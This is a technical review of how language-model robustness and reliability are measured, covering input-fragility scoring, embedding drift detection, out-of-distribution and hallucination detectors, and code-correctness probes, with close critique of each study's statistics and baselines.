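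Even where its conditions hold, the theorem does not imply that the output changes much. If a model shrank every distance by a factor of 1,000, a sharp corner in the input space would still be a sharp corner in the output space, but a small edit could have only a tiny effect. Stability depends on how much distances grow, and the theorem sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on that growth.

*Sticking to the Mean* (2025) measures the effect of particular tokens in models that turn sentences into vectors for comparison. In the model ST5-base, adding the token "lucrarea" several times to one sentence in a pair pulled the pair's similarity towards a middling value. Other models had similar "sticky" tokens. A comparable experiment for the tokens Robinson and colleagues flagged would replace each one with an unflagged synonym that is about as common, then compare how much the answers vary under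 small edits.

Typos would complicate such an experiment, because a misspelled word often splits into different tokens and the flagged token may disappear. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) concludes that tokenization affects a model's robustness in ways that its internal geometry alone does not reveal.

### One vector for each input

*SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the token cloud, partly because earlier work by Robinson had found it too irregular. It scores the fragility of each input in a dataset by comparing that input with others in the dataset, so it doesn't need any perturbed texts.

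The method first turns each text into one vector. It averages the outputs of the first layer's attention heads to get one vector per token, then takes a weighted average over the tokens. For example, two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 0.75 and 0.25 give (0.75, 0.25). Repeating these steps in the last layer gives a second vector for the same text. Texts of any length can be compared this way, but the "input" vector from the first layer already includes the effect of that layer's attention. If most of a typo's effect occurs there, the score may miss it.

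Distance mapping distortion compares the distances between inputs in the two layers. Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2024) had earlier used it for graph neural networks in *SAGMAN*. They warn that the measure is meaningful only if both sets of points lie near low-dimensional manifolds. Averaging the tokens does not guarantee this, and the experiments with language models do not test it. Robinson and colleagues' test works on any point cloud, so one could use it to check the pooled vectors for violations.

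### Distance as electrical resistance

For each layer, SALMAN joins every input to its k nearest neighbours, with k between 10 and 70 in the experiments. Each edge gets a weight of one divided by the squared distance between its ends. SALMAN then treats the graph as an electrical circuit and measures the distance between two inputs by their effective resistance, instead of using the straight-line distance between their vectors directly.

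In this circuit, each edge is a resistor whose resistance is one divided by its weight. The effective resistance between two points is the voltage needed to push a current of 1 amp from one to the other. For example, if three points A, B and C have edges of resistance 1 from A to B and from B to C, current from A to C has to pass through both edges, so the effective resistance is 1 + 1 = 2. Adding an edge from A to C gives the current a second route. If the new edge has resistance 1, the route through B still has resistance 2, and the effective resistance becomes 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Closing the path into a triangle cuts the distance between A and C to a third of its previous value, even though neither point has moved.

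For larger graphs, the calculation uses the Laplacian matrix L. Its diagonal holds the total weight of the edges at each point, and its other entries are the edge weights with a minus sign. If L⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing L has to an inverse, then

R(p, q) = L⁺(p, p) + L⁺(q, q) − 2L⁺(p, q)

Before calculating distances, SALMAN removes edges that matter little because current can easily flow through other edges instead. It multiplies each edge's weight by the effective resistance between its ends and removes the edges with the lowest products first. The product is 1 for each edge in the path from A to C, where there is no other route, and 2/3 for each edge in the triangle.

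Cheng and colleagues checked the pruning on three standard graphs unrelated to language. With the mildest setting, the resistances before and after pruning had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, but the relative error was still 25% to 35%, and the next step magnifies such errors.

### The distortion ratio and the score

The distortion ratio γ of two inputs is their effective resistance in the last layer's graph divided by their effective resistance in the first layer's graph. A high ratio means that the model pushes similar inputs apart, which corresponds to a large local Lipschitz constant. A low ratio means that it squeezes them together. An input's SALMAN score is the average, over its neighbours, of

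γ³ + 1/γ³

A neighbour with a ratio of 1 contributes 1 + 1 = 2, the minimum. A ratio of 0.5 contributes 0.125 + 8, or about 8.1, and a ratio of 4 contributes about 64.0. The score therefore depends mostly on the most distorted pairs. An input with nine neighbours at a ratio of 1 and one at 4 scores about 8.2, slightly more than an input whose ten neighbours all have a ratio of 0.5. Cubing would turn a 35% error in one resistance into a factor of about 2.5, although similar errors in the two graphs would partly cancel.

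The exponent of 3 comes from a theorem connecting the score to the matrices of the two graphs, not from data on how models fail. The proof assumes that the difference between two neighbours lies almost entirely along one of the directions in which the model stretches or shrinks distances, but real pairs will usually differ along several.

Counting compression as fragility is debatable. In SAGMAN, a small ratio means the model is stable in that region, whereas in SALMAN a very small ratio raises the score as much as a very large one. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model is also unreliable if it makes different inputs too similar. That can be true, for example if it maps "the film is good" and "the film is not good" to the same point. But a sentiment classifier is supposed to bring differently worded positive reviews together, and a model that ignores harmless changes of wording will also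 bring the reworded inputs together.

Including compression helped in some tests, though usually not by much. Cheng and colleagues compared a ranking based only on the largest ratio with one that also used the smallest. They measured how similar a model's representations were before and after synonym substitutions. For BERT on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, adding the smallest ratio widened the gap in similarity between robust and fragile inputs from 0.009 to 0.032. For Llama 2 7B on film reviews, the gap hardly changed.

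The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose every ratio around one input is 0.5 and every ratio around another is 1, giving scores of 8.1 and 2. If all the vectors in the last layer were 1.41 times as long, their squared distances and the resistances would double. The ratios would become 1 and 2, and the two scores would swap. SALMAN's description includes no step that puts the two layers on a common scale, so a difference in typical vector length between them could affect which inputs count as fragile.

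### What happened when the inputs were edited

To test the ranking, Cheng and colleagues took the 1% of inputs with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. They deleted, inserted or swapped pieces of text, making edits of equal size in both groups, and measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations before and after. A similarity of 1 means the vector's direction did not change. They used SST-2, a collection of film review excerpts labelled positive or negative, and MNLI, a larger collection of sentence pairs for the same kind of task as RTE.

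| Model | SST-2, most robust 1% | SST-2, least robust 1% | MNLI, most robust 1% | MNLI, least robust 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.991 | 0.871 | 0.990 | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| DistilBERT | 0.996 | 0.940 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| ALBERT | 0.996 | 0.828 | 0.995 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2 | 0.999 | 0.915 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.993 | 0.984 |

The inputs that SALMAN ranked as fragile changed more than those it ranked as robust in all 12 comparisons. For BERT on SST-2, the average similarity was 0.871 in the fragile group and 0.991 in the robust group, so the shortfall from 1 was about 14 times as large in the fragile group. This is direct evidence that distances between unedited inputs can help predict the effect of edits. The work on flagged tokens provides no such evidence.

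However, the comparison leaves out the other 98% of inputs. A score could pick out a few extreme cases and still be useless for ordering the rest, and someone deciding whether to trust an answer will usually have an input from the middle. A rank correlation between score and change over the whole dataset would be more informative.

Text length might also explain part of the gap. Changing one word alters a much larger share of a three-word text than of a thirty-word one, and keeping the size of the edit equal does not remove this difference. If short texts tend to get high scores, ranking texts by length might do nearly as well as ranking them by score.

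Cheng and colleagues compared SALMAN with two simpler rankings, using GPT-2 and synonym substitutions. One ranked inputs by the magnitude of their embeddings. The other used the Jacobian, the table of rates at which a model's outputs change with its inputs. The figures below are the robust group's similarity minus the fragile group's, so a useful ranking should give a clearly positive number.

| Ranking | SST-2 | MNLI |
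|---|---|---|
| Embedding magnitude | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| Jacobian | −0.0001 | 0.015 |
| SALMAN | 0.021 | 0.027 |

The published comparison reports every gap as a positive number, but on SST-2 both baselines put the groups in the wrong order. SALMAN clearly did better there, but its advantage over the Jacobian was smaller on MNLI.

The choice of k complicates these results. For GPT-2 on MNLI, Cheng and colleagues used 50 neighbours for simple edits, 70 for synonym substitutions and 20 for a third set of attacks. A score that doesn't depend on perturbations shouldn't need a different setting for each kind, and if they picked the values that gave the best results, the reported gaps are too large. A separate test on SST-2 with k at 15, 20 and 30 is somewhat reassuring, because the fragile group changed more at all three values, although the change in its output nearly doubled between 20 and 30.

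That test used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical. The divergence is closer to what users see than a change in a hidden vector is. With k at 30, the average divergence for GPT-2 was 0.19 in the fragile group and less than 0.000001 in the robust group. For Llama 2 7B on RTE, the contrast was much weaker, with values of 0.77 and 0.48 under the ranking that combined the largest and smallest ratios.

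None of these figures measures how often an edit turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the distance a representation moves is not enough to determine that. The model's own confidence would also be a natural baseline, since uncertain answers are often easier to change. The ranking helped find inputs that were more vulnerable to deliberate attack, which suggests it has some connection with the model's behaviour.

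### Training on the fragile inputs

The evidence closest to task performance comes from Cheng and colleagues, who gave fragile inputs more weight than robust ones during fine-tuning. In one version, the weight falls steadily from 1 for the most fragile input to 0 for the most robust. In another, the most fragile quarter of inputs can get double weight and the most robust 5% almost none.

They combined the weighting with ROSE, an existing training method that discards parameter changes likely to make a model less robust. They then tested RoBERTa on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and on AdvGLUE, a version with inputs designed to mislead models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

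| Task | GLUE, ROSE alone | GLUE, with SALMAN weights | AdvGLUE, ROSE alone | AdvGLUE, with SALMAN weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.84 | 94.84 | 37.67 | 41.22 |
| RTE | 78.34 | 78.34 | 35.49 | 40.75 |
| QNLI | 92.19 | 92.81 | 44.19 | 48.02 |

Accuracy on the misleading inputs rose by about 4 to 5 points without any loss on ordinary ones. Even the improved scores are below the 50% that guessing would give, since all three tasks have two possible answers.

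It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from SALMAN's ranking. Other ways of emphasising difficult examples might also help, and the comparison does not include an alternative such as weighting inputs by the model's error on them. The published figures also lack ranges across repeated training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### The influence of the other inputs

An input's SALMAN score depends on the rest of the dataset. Adding texts can change the input's neighbours or open new routes through the graph, as the extra edge did in the triangle, and so change the score even if the model and the input stay the same. The same film review could therefore get different scores in two different collections. To score a new prompt, one would first have to place it in both graphs. Scoring all of SST-2 (about 67,000 inputs) took around 11 minutes, and scoring MNLI (about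 393,000) took 1.7 hours.

The neighbours are also real texts, not misspelled versions of the input. The method therefore tests robustness only if typos and synonyms move an input in roughly the same directions in which natural sentences differ. A typo that splits a word into rare fragments may well move the input in a different direction.

Large graphs raise a further difficulty. In *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading* (2010), a mathematical analysis shows that, as several common kinds of graph grow, the effective resistance between points u and v approaches

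1/d_u + 1/d_v

where d is the degree, the total weight of the edges at a point. This includes nearest-neighbour graphs like SALMAN's. The formula has no term for how far apart the two points are, and the paper calls the result "completely meaningless as a distance". According to *Effective resistance in metric spaces* (2023), the problem can begin at around 1,000 points, far fewer than in SST-2.

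If this happened in SALMAN's graphs, the distortion ratio would mostly compare how crowded an input's surroundings are in the two layers. Suppose two inputs each have 20 edges in the first graph and 5 in the last, all of weight 1. The formula gives resistances of 0.1 and 0.4, so the ratio is 4 and the pair contributes 64 to the score, regardless of the distance between the inputs.

The problem may be milder for SALMAN, which compares neighbours and prunes its graphs, keeping degrees low. *Effective Resistance-based Germination of Seed Sets for Community Detection* (2018) points out that the proofs require every point's degree to grow with the graph, and that the limit has been shown to be a problem only for points far apart. *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) shows that density matters a lot. In graphs of 512 points, a formula based on degrees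 and distance explained only 20% of the variation in resistance when k, which controls the number of connections, was 5. At k = 20 it explained 96%, and distance had almost no influence.

One can check a particular graph directly. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) reports the median difference between the resistance and the degree formula, as a fraction of the resistance, over pairs of points with no edge between them. Neighbouring pairs would matter more for SALMAN because they determine the score. If the median were close to zero for those pairs, simply comparing how crowded each input's surroundings are in the two layers would give almost the same ranking.

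## Detecting distribution shift and predicting errors

SALMAN scores an input by comparing it with the rest of a dataset, so its scores may mean little once a system receives a different kind of text. Suppose a tool that summarises news articles begins to receive medical notes. Its operators might want to know that the inputs as a whole have changed, that a particular note is unfamiliar, or that a particular summary is wrong. A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. The tool may summarise an unfamiliar note correctly but make up a quotation when summarising an ordinary article, and a single odd note among thousands of articles hardly changes the inputs as a whole.

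### Watching a stream of inputs

The usual way to monitor a stream of texts is to turn each text into a single vector with an embedding model and compare recent vectors with older ones. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, uses sliding windows of 200 texts. For each window, Kaleche scales every vector to length 1, keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most, and computes a Vietoris-Rips barcode. The detector's score is the difference between a summary of this barcode and that summary's average over a reference period.

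Barcodes could help detect a shift when simpler statistics stay the same. Suppose half the points in a window lie at −1 on a line and half at 1. In a later window, half lie at 0 and a quarter at each of −1.414 and 1.414. Both windows have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. But two clusters 2 units apart have become three clusters spaced 1.414 units apart, so one H0 bar of length 2 has become two bars of length 1.414 (ignoring bars of length 0). The 1-Wasserstein distance between the two barcodes, which adds up the shifts over all bars, is about 1.29.

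In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang tested eight topological features and six classical detectors on drift that is hard to detect from the average vector. The three types of drift were subtopic reweighting, which roughly preserves the average; geometric reorganisation, which preserves it exactly; and style perturbation. The tests covered two datasets, two embedding models and five random seeds.

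The Wasserstein distance between H0 barcodes detected geometric reorganisation with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best classical detector. Classical detectors were better at detecting subtopic reweighting, and all methods were only moderately good at detecting changes of style. The topological methods took 37 to 45 milliseconds per window, fast enough for many uses.

The H0 result mostly reflects the spacing between points and gives no evidence about loops, because the distance between two H0 barcodes largely compares two sorted lists of spanning-tree edge lengths.

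### The bandwidth of the rival test

Yang's best classical detector was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections by the average similarity of their points. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which applies it to language models' answers, gives the definition

MMD² = E k(A, A′) + E k(B, B′) − 2 E k(A, B)

where A and A′ are random points from one collection, B and B′ are random points from the other, E is the average, and the kernel k measures the similarity of two points. A common kernel is exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. For the clusters above, MMD² is about 0.036 when σ is 1 and about 2 billionths when σ is 10. Ordinary variation between windows would completely hide the smaller value.

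Kaleche found that the best bandwidth is close to the size of the feature that changes. Across 26 measurements, the median ratio of bandwidth to feature size was 1.12, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52. With a bandwidth estimated from the data, the kernel test reached an AUC of at least 0.95. Yang's gap of 0.076 may therefore depend on how well the bandwidth suited the drift, as well as on the merits of barcodes.

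The choice of barcode summary matters just as much. Kaleche altered a stream without changing its covariance and set the cut-off to allow 1% false alarms. Total persistence detected 75% of the altered windows. The first persistence landscape, a curve that depends only on the most prominent bar at each joining distance, detected none. Kaleche had at first attributed several of the landscape's weaknesses to persistent homology itself.

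Even when barcodes were summarised well, kurtosis worked at least as well wherever they worked, with 1/116 of the computation. Kurtosis is a fourth-power statistic that describes how much points vary in their distance from the centre. Kaleche also optimised a change so that the mean, covariance, neighbour density and kurtosis would not detect it. Persistent homology did not detect it either, and only the kernel test with a matching bandwidth detected it.

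Kurtosis can't replace barcodes in every case, though. Kaleche constructs a ring with the same mean, covariance and kurtosis as a filled disc. In samples of 1,200 points, the longest H1 bar was 0.455 for the ring and 0.118 for the disc. More generally, Kaleche proves that a polynomial statistic guaranteed to detect a feature of size ε containing a share f of the points must have a degree of at least

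log(1/f) / (2ε)

In data with coordinates between −1 and 1, a polynomial statistic would need a degree of at least 12 to detect a feature of size 0.1 that contains a tenth of the points. The mean has degree 1, the covariance 2 and kurtosis 4. This is a good argument for looking beyond low-degree statistics, but the kernel test, like barcodes, isn't a polynomial statistic, and it performed better than barcodes in Kaleche's experiments.

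### How many alarms are correct

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose it detects 90% of drifted windows, raises a false alarm for 5% of normal ones, and drift affects 1 window in 100. Of 10,000 windows, 100 have drifted, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 normal windows. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

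In general, if a share p of windows has drifted, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a, the share of correct alarms is

dp / (dp + a(1 − p))

The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on p. If the scores of normal and drifted windows follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.98 to match the example's 90% detection rate at 5% false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, Yang's AUC of 0.858 corresponds to detecting about 45% of drifted windows, and 0.782 to about 29%. With drift in 1 window in 100, about 8% and 6% of the alarms, respectively, would be correct.

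Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few extra cases. With Kaleche's figures of 75% detection and 1% false alarms, about 43% of alarms would be correct, even though the detection rate is lower than in the first example. Operators could also wait for two alarms in a row. If the drift lasts and errors in the two windows are independent, the 90% detector would catch 81% of cases and raise false alarms 0.25% of the time, so about 77% of its alarms would be correct. However, sliding windows share most of their texts, so their errors are not independent and the real gain would be smaller.

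Fifteen percent may be good enough if an alarm only requires someone to read a few recent inputs, but not if it shuts the system down.

### Flagging one unfamiliar text

Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, tried to detect individual out-of-distribution texts. Their in-distribution texts were headlines and abstracts of politics and entertainment articles from HuffPost. They built a graph from each of BERT's 144 attention maps, using the larger of the two weights between each pair of tokens. From each graph's barcode they took the entropy and two measures of overall size for each dimension from H0 to H3, which gave 12 numbers per graph and 1,728 per text.

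They compared these features with a standard alternative, the final hidden state of the marker that BERT adds at the start of a text. In both cases, the score was either the distance to the fifth-nearest familiar text or the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of the nearest class. The detector therefore needed no examples of unfamiliar text, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what that text will be like. The table gives the AUC for the better of the two distances, both for BERT as originally trained and after further training to tell politics from entertainment.

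| Unfamiliar texts | Barcodes, original BERT | Start marker, original BERT | Barcodes, further training | Start marker, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.940 | 0.799 | 0.958 | 0.814 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.572 | 0.897 | 0.551 | 0.949 |
| HuffPost business news | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.570 | 0.885 |

Barcodes clearly did better on film reviews and were close to chance on news. Pollano et al. attribute this to the features being sensitive to sentence structure and flow rather than meaning.

 

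For example, the barcode features matched a story about a dust storm in Belarus with one about cuts to foreign food aid.

Length may explain much of the barcode method's success on film reviews, which tend to be far longer than a headline and abstract. If the H0 bars in a text of n tokens are about equally long, their entropy is close to log(n − 1), which is 3.9 for 50 tokens and 5.7 for 300. One of the reviews the method flagged most confidently also contained HTML line-break tags and a string of asterisks. A detector that only counts words and unusual symbols would be a useful baseline.

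With a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar texts, the barcode method flagged about 91% of the film reviews, about 11% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and under 8% of the business articles. The rates for film reviews are nearly the same as those in the calculation above. If 1 text in 100 were a film review, only about 15% of the method's alarms would be correct.

These rates also show that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be very different from detecting wrong answers. A classifier that chooses between politics and entertainment could reasonably label a film review "entertainment", so many of the alarms would be for acceptable answers. Both labels are wrong for a business article, yet the barcode method failed to flag more than 92% of these articles.

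### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, trained a confidence score to predict errors directly. They used BERT models that judge whether English, Italian or Russian sentences are grammatical, and one that distinguishes human text from GPT-2's. A small additional network computed the score from four groups of features:

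- counts of edges, loops and components in each attention graph
- barcode statistics, such as the sum, variance and entropy of bar lengths
- the difference between each attention map and simple patterns, such as attending only to the previous token
- cross-barcodes, which compare the attention graphs of two heads.

No dataset gives the correct confidence for each answer, so the network has to learn it indirectly. If BERT gives the correct class a probability of p and the confidence score is s, the training replaces p with sp + (1 − s) and minimises

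−log(sp + 1 − s) − λ log s

Lowering s moves the prediction towards the correct answer, but the second term penalizes this. Suppose λ is 0.5. When p is 0.1, the loss is 2.30 for s = 1 and 0.94 for s = 0.5, so low confidence is better. When p is 0.95, the loss is 0.05 for s = 1 and 0.37 for s = 0.5, so high confidence is better.

To test the scores, Kostenok and colleagues removed the least confident answers step by step and plotted the accuracy of the rest. The table gives the area between this curve and the original accuracy. A larger area means the score ranks errors better.

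| Method | English | Italian | Russian | Human or GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.122 |
| Best other baseline | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Topological, without cross-barcodes | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.132 |
| Topological, with cross-barcodes | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.139 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 0.156 |

The other baselines included repeated runs with some neurons switched off, distances between hidden states, and the same small network trained on hidden states. The full topological method beat the best of them by 17% in English, 8% in Italian, 6% in Russian and 3% on GPT-2 text. Without cross-barcodes, it was ahead only in English.

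Cross-barcodes therefore account for nearly all of the gain, and Kostenok and colleagues kept only the few most useful pairs of heads. In their English trials, adding a pair usually left the area between 0.085 and 0.091, while the best pair raised it to 0.096. If they chose the pairs using the test sentences, the final figures would be too high. BERT misjudged only about 79 of the 527 English test sentences, so ranking a few sentences well by chance could noticeably change the area. The training and test sentences also came from the same benchmarks, so these results don't show how well the score would work after a distribution shift.

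### Answers that the prompt does not support

Text-generating models can hallucinate, meaning they make false or unsupported statements. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method for detecting hallucinations in answers that should be based on a text in the prompt. TOHA measures how strongly the answer's tokens connect to the prompt.

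As in other attention graphs, the distance between two tokens is one minus the attention weight. TOHA sets all distances within the prompt to 0, computes the H0 barcode and adds up the bar lengths. This sum is the smallest total edge length needed to connect every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. TOHA then divides this sum by the number of answer tokens.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is 0.4 from the nearest prompt token. The second is 0.9 from the prompt but 0.7 from the first token, so it attaches to the first. The total is 1.1 and the score is 0.55. If the second token were 0.2 from the prompt, the total would be 0.6 and the score 0.3.

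TOHA uses about 100 labelled answers to find up to ten attention heads whose scores are higher for hallucinations, then averages their scores. Leaving out links within the prompt was important. On MS MARCO, a set of questions with long answers, using the spanning tree of the whole graph gave an AUC below 0.4 in both models tested, while TOHA reached at least 0.65.

Bazarova and colleagues compared TOHA with eight other methods on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows TOHA's AUC and that of the best other method on conversational questions (CoQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD) and one-sentence summaries (XSum).

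| Model | CoQA, TOHA | CoQA, best other | SQuAD, TOHA | SQuAD, best other | XSum, TOHA | XSum, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

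TOHA led by a wide margin on the Llama 2 models but not on the two newer models. On CoQA with Llama 3.1, SelfCheckGPT, which generates further answers and checks whether they agree, did better. But TOHA took only about a seventh as long as SelfCheckGPT did when generating a single extra answer.

The study includes some of the simple baselines that other topological work lacks. With the same 100 labelled examples, a linear classifier on Llama 2 13B's internal states reached 0.65 on CoQA, while TOHA reached 0.92. In Llama 2 7B, a baseline that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer reached 0.76, while TOHA reached 0.90. A closer baseline would be the distance from each answer token to its nearest prompt token, which differs from TOHA only when a token attaches through another answer token.

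The evidence on transfer between datasets is weaker. For Mistral 7B, Bazarova and colleagues chose the heads on one dataset and tested them on another. On XSum and a collection of news summaries, they found no statistically significant drop in performance. But each result averages only five runs, and TOHA's AUC on the news summaries was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Even a fall to 0.50, which is chance, could easily have been statistically insignificant. On the other datasets, they describe performance after transfer only as competitive.

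### Following loops through the layers

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, follow changes in attention from layer to layer. They average the attention maps in each layer and keep only the strongest links. Ordinary persistent homology only allows a graph to grow, but links can also disappear between layers. HalluZig therefore uses zigzag persistence, which connects each layer's graph to the next through the union of the two. Each bar in the output shows the layers through which a loop survives, and they train a classifier on these bars to detect hallucinations.

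On FAVA, a collection of generated passages with human labels, the best version of HalluZig had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.83 across three models. LLM-Check, which uses simple attention statistics, had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.72. The comparison favours HalluZig because HalluZig learns from labelled examples and LLM-Check doesn't. The AUCs also make HalluZig look better than it would be in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 27% of hallucinations in Llama 2 7B, 36% in Vicuna 7B and 46% in Llama 3 8B.

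Hallucinations are often much more common than drift, so many of the alarms could still be correct. If one passage in five contained a hallucination, about 70% of alarms for Llama 3 8B would be correct. But the detector would miss more than half of the hallucinations, so a passage without an alarm would not be safe to trust.

Samaga and colleagues also report that their signatures transfer between models without retraining. This would help anyone who replaces a model, but it does not show that the detector would work on a new kind of question.

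### Changing the benchmark

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests transfer more strictly. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then answered yes or no when asked whether each program was correct. Campos and colleagues tried to predict whether the program was correct and, separately, whether the model's verdict was right. None of their six predictors is topological, but five use the model's hidden states.

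The two benchmarks are LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks with software libraries). The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the verdict was correct. The probe is a linear classifier on the hidden state. The value probe uses only six directions in the hidden state, chosen because changing them changes the verdict.

| Model and predictor | Trained and tested on LiveCodeBench | Moved to BigCodeBench | Trained and tested on BigCodeBench | Moved to LiveCodeBench |
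|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, own confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss, own confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.605 |

The gpt-oss probe's score fell from 0.829 to slightly below chance when the benchmark changed. No predictor of verdicts transferred reliably in both directions. A good result on one benchmark, such as TOHA's 0.96 on SQuAD, is therefore weak evidence about performance on another.

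TOHA might transfer better than a probe because it has much less to fit. Its formula is fixed, and only the choice of up to ten heads remains. But simplicity alone did not help in the code study. When Campos and colleagues changed the programming language instead of the benchmark, the six chosen directions in Qwen3-Coder had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for six random directions.

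Predictions of whether the program itself was correct transferred better, largely because the predictors detected difficult problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used the hidden state before the model wrote any code had an AUC of 0.891, about the same as the 0.886 of a probe that used the finished program. But among programs for the same problem, the early probe's AUC was only 0.514, so it could help someone decide which problems need checking but not which of several programs to keep.

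The published AUCs for TOHA and HalluZig also combine answers to different prompts, so they could partly reflect which prompts are difficult. Generating several answers to each prompt and comparing the scores of right and wrong answers within each set would show how much of the signal depends on the answer rather than the prompt.

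## Whether changes in shape track changes in output

Researchers have to record the hidden states and the output for the same inputs to find out whether a change in shape accompanies a worse answer. Few have done this, and most of those who did measured how much the output changed, not whether it became wrong.

### Six perturbations of the same text

Chan and colleagues perturbed 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in six ways. They ran four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on the clean and perturbed passages and measured output divergence and loss. Output divergence is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the text a model generates after the clean passage into the text it generates after the perturbed one, divided by the length of the longer text. The loss, which is lower when the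 model predicts better, is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it.

The table shows the averages for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%.

| Perturbation | Output divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Typos | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
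| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.02 |

Random tokens and random words changed the generated text about equally, but random tokens raised the loss much more. Random characters changed the text most, yet gave a lower loss than either. Which perturbation is worst therefore depends on the output measure.

One reason may be that the loss also depends on how predictable the perturbed text is. The published formula appears to score the text that the model reads, including the tokens introduced by the perturbation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and no predictor can average a loss below log 50,257, about 10.8, on tokens drawn from it at random. If 30% of the tokens are random and the model predicts the rest as well as before, the loss is at least 0.3 × 10.8 + 0.7 × 3.92, or about 6.0. So about 2.1 points of the 4.7-point rise would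 occur even if the random tokens did not worsen the model's predictions of the other tokens. The results for random characters are consistent with this explanation. Their loss fell from 7.21 to 6.73 when the rate rose from 30% to 50%, probably because a random character is easier to predict than a token drawn from the whole vocabulary.

The rates are also not comparable across rows. Replacing 30% of words leaves 70% intact, whereas giving each character a 30% chance of being replaced leaves only 17% of five-letter words intact. Output divergence counts edits regardless of meaning, so two correct continuations worded differently can score as high as a correct one and a wrong one. Chan and colleagues did not score any task, so their results concern the model's stability and do not show whether it is reliable.

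### What the dimension estimate picks up

For the inside of the model, Chan and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN (two nearest neighbours). Each point is one token's hidden state. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and there are N points, the estimate is

d = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

The dimension is one divided by the average log ratio. The formula works because in a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its edge, so a point's second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its first. An average log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20, and an average of 0.5 gives 2. Doubling every distance doesn't change the result, because the ratios stay the same.

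Misspelled text lowers this estimate in GPT-2's early layers, and random tokens raise it. Both change the output a lot, so neither a rise nor a fall on its own indicates damage.

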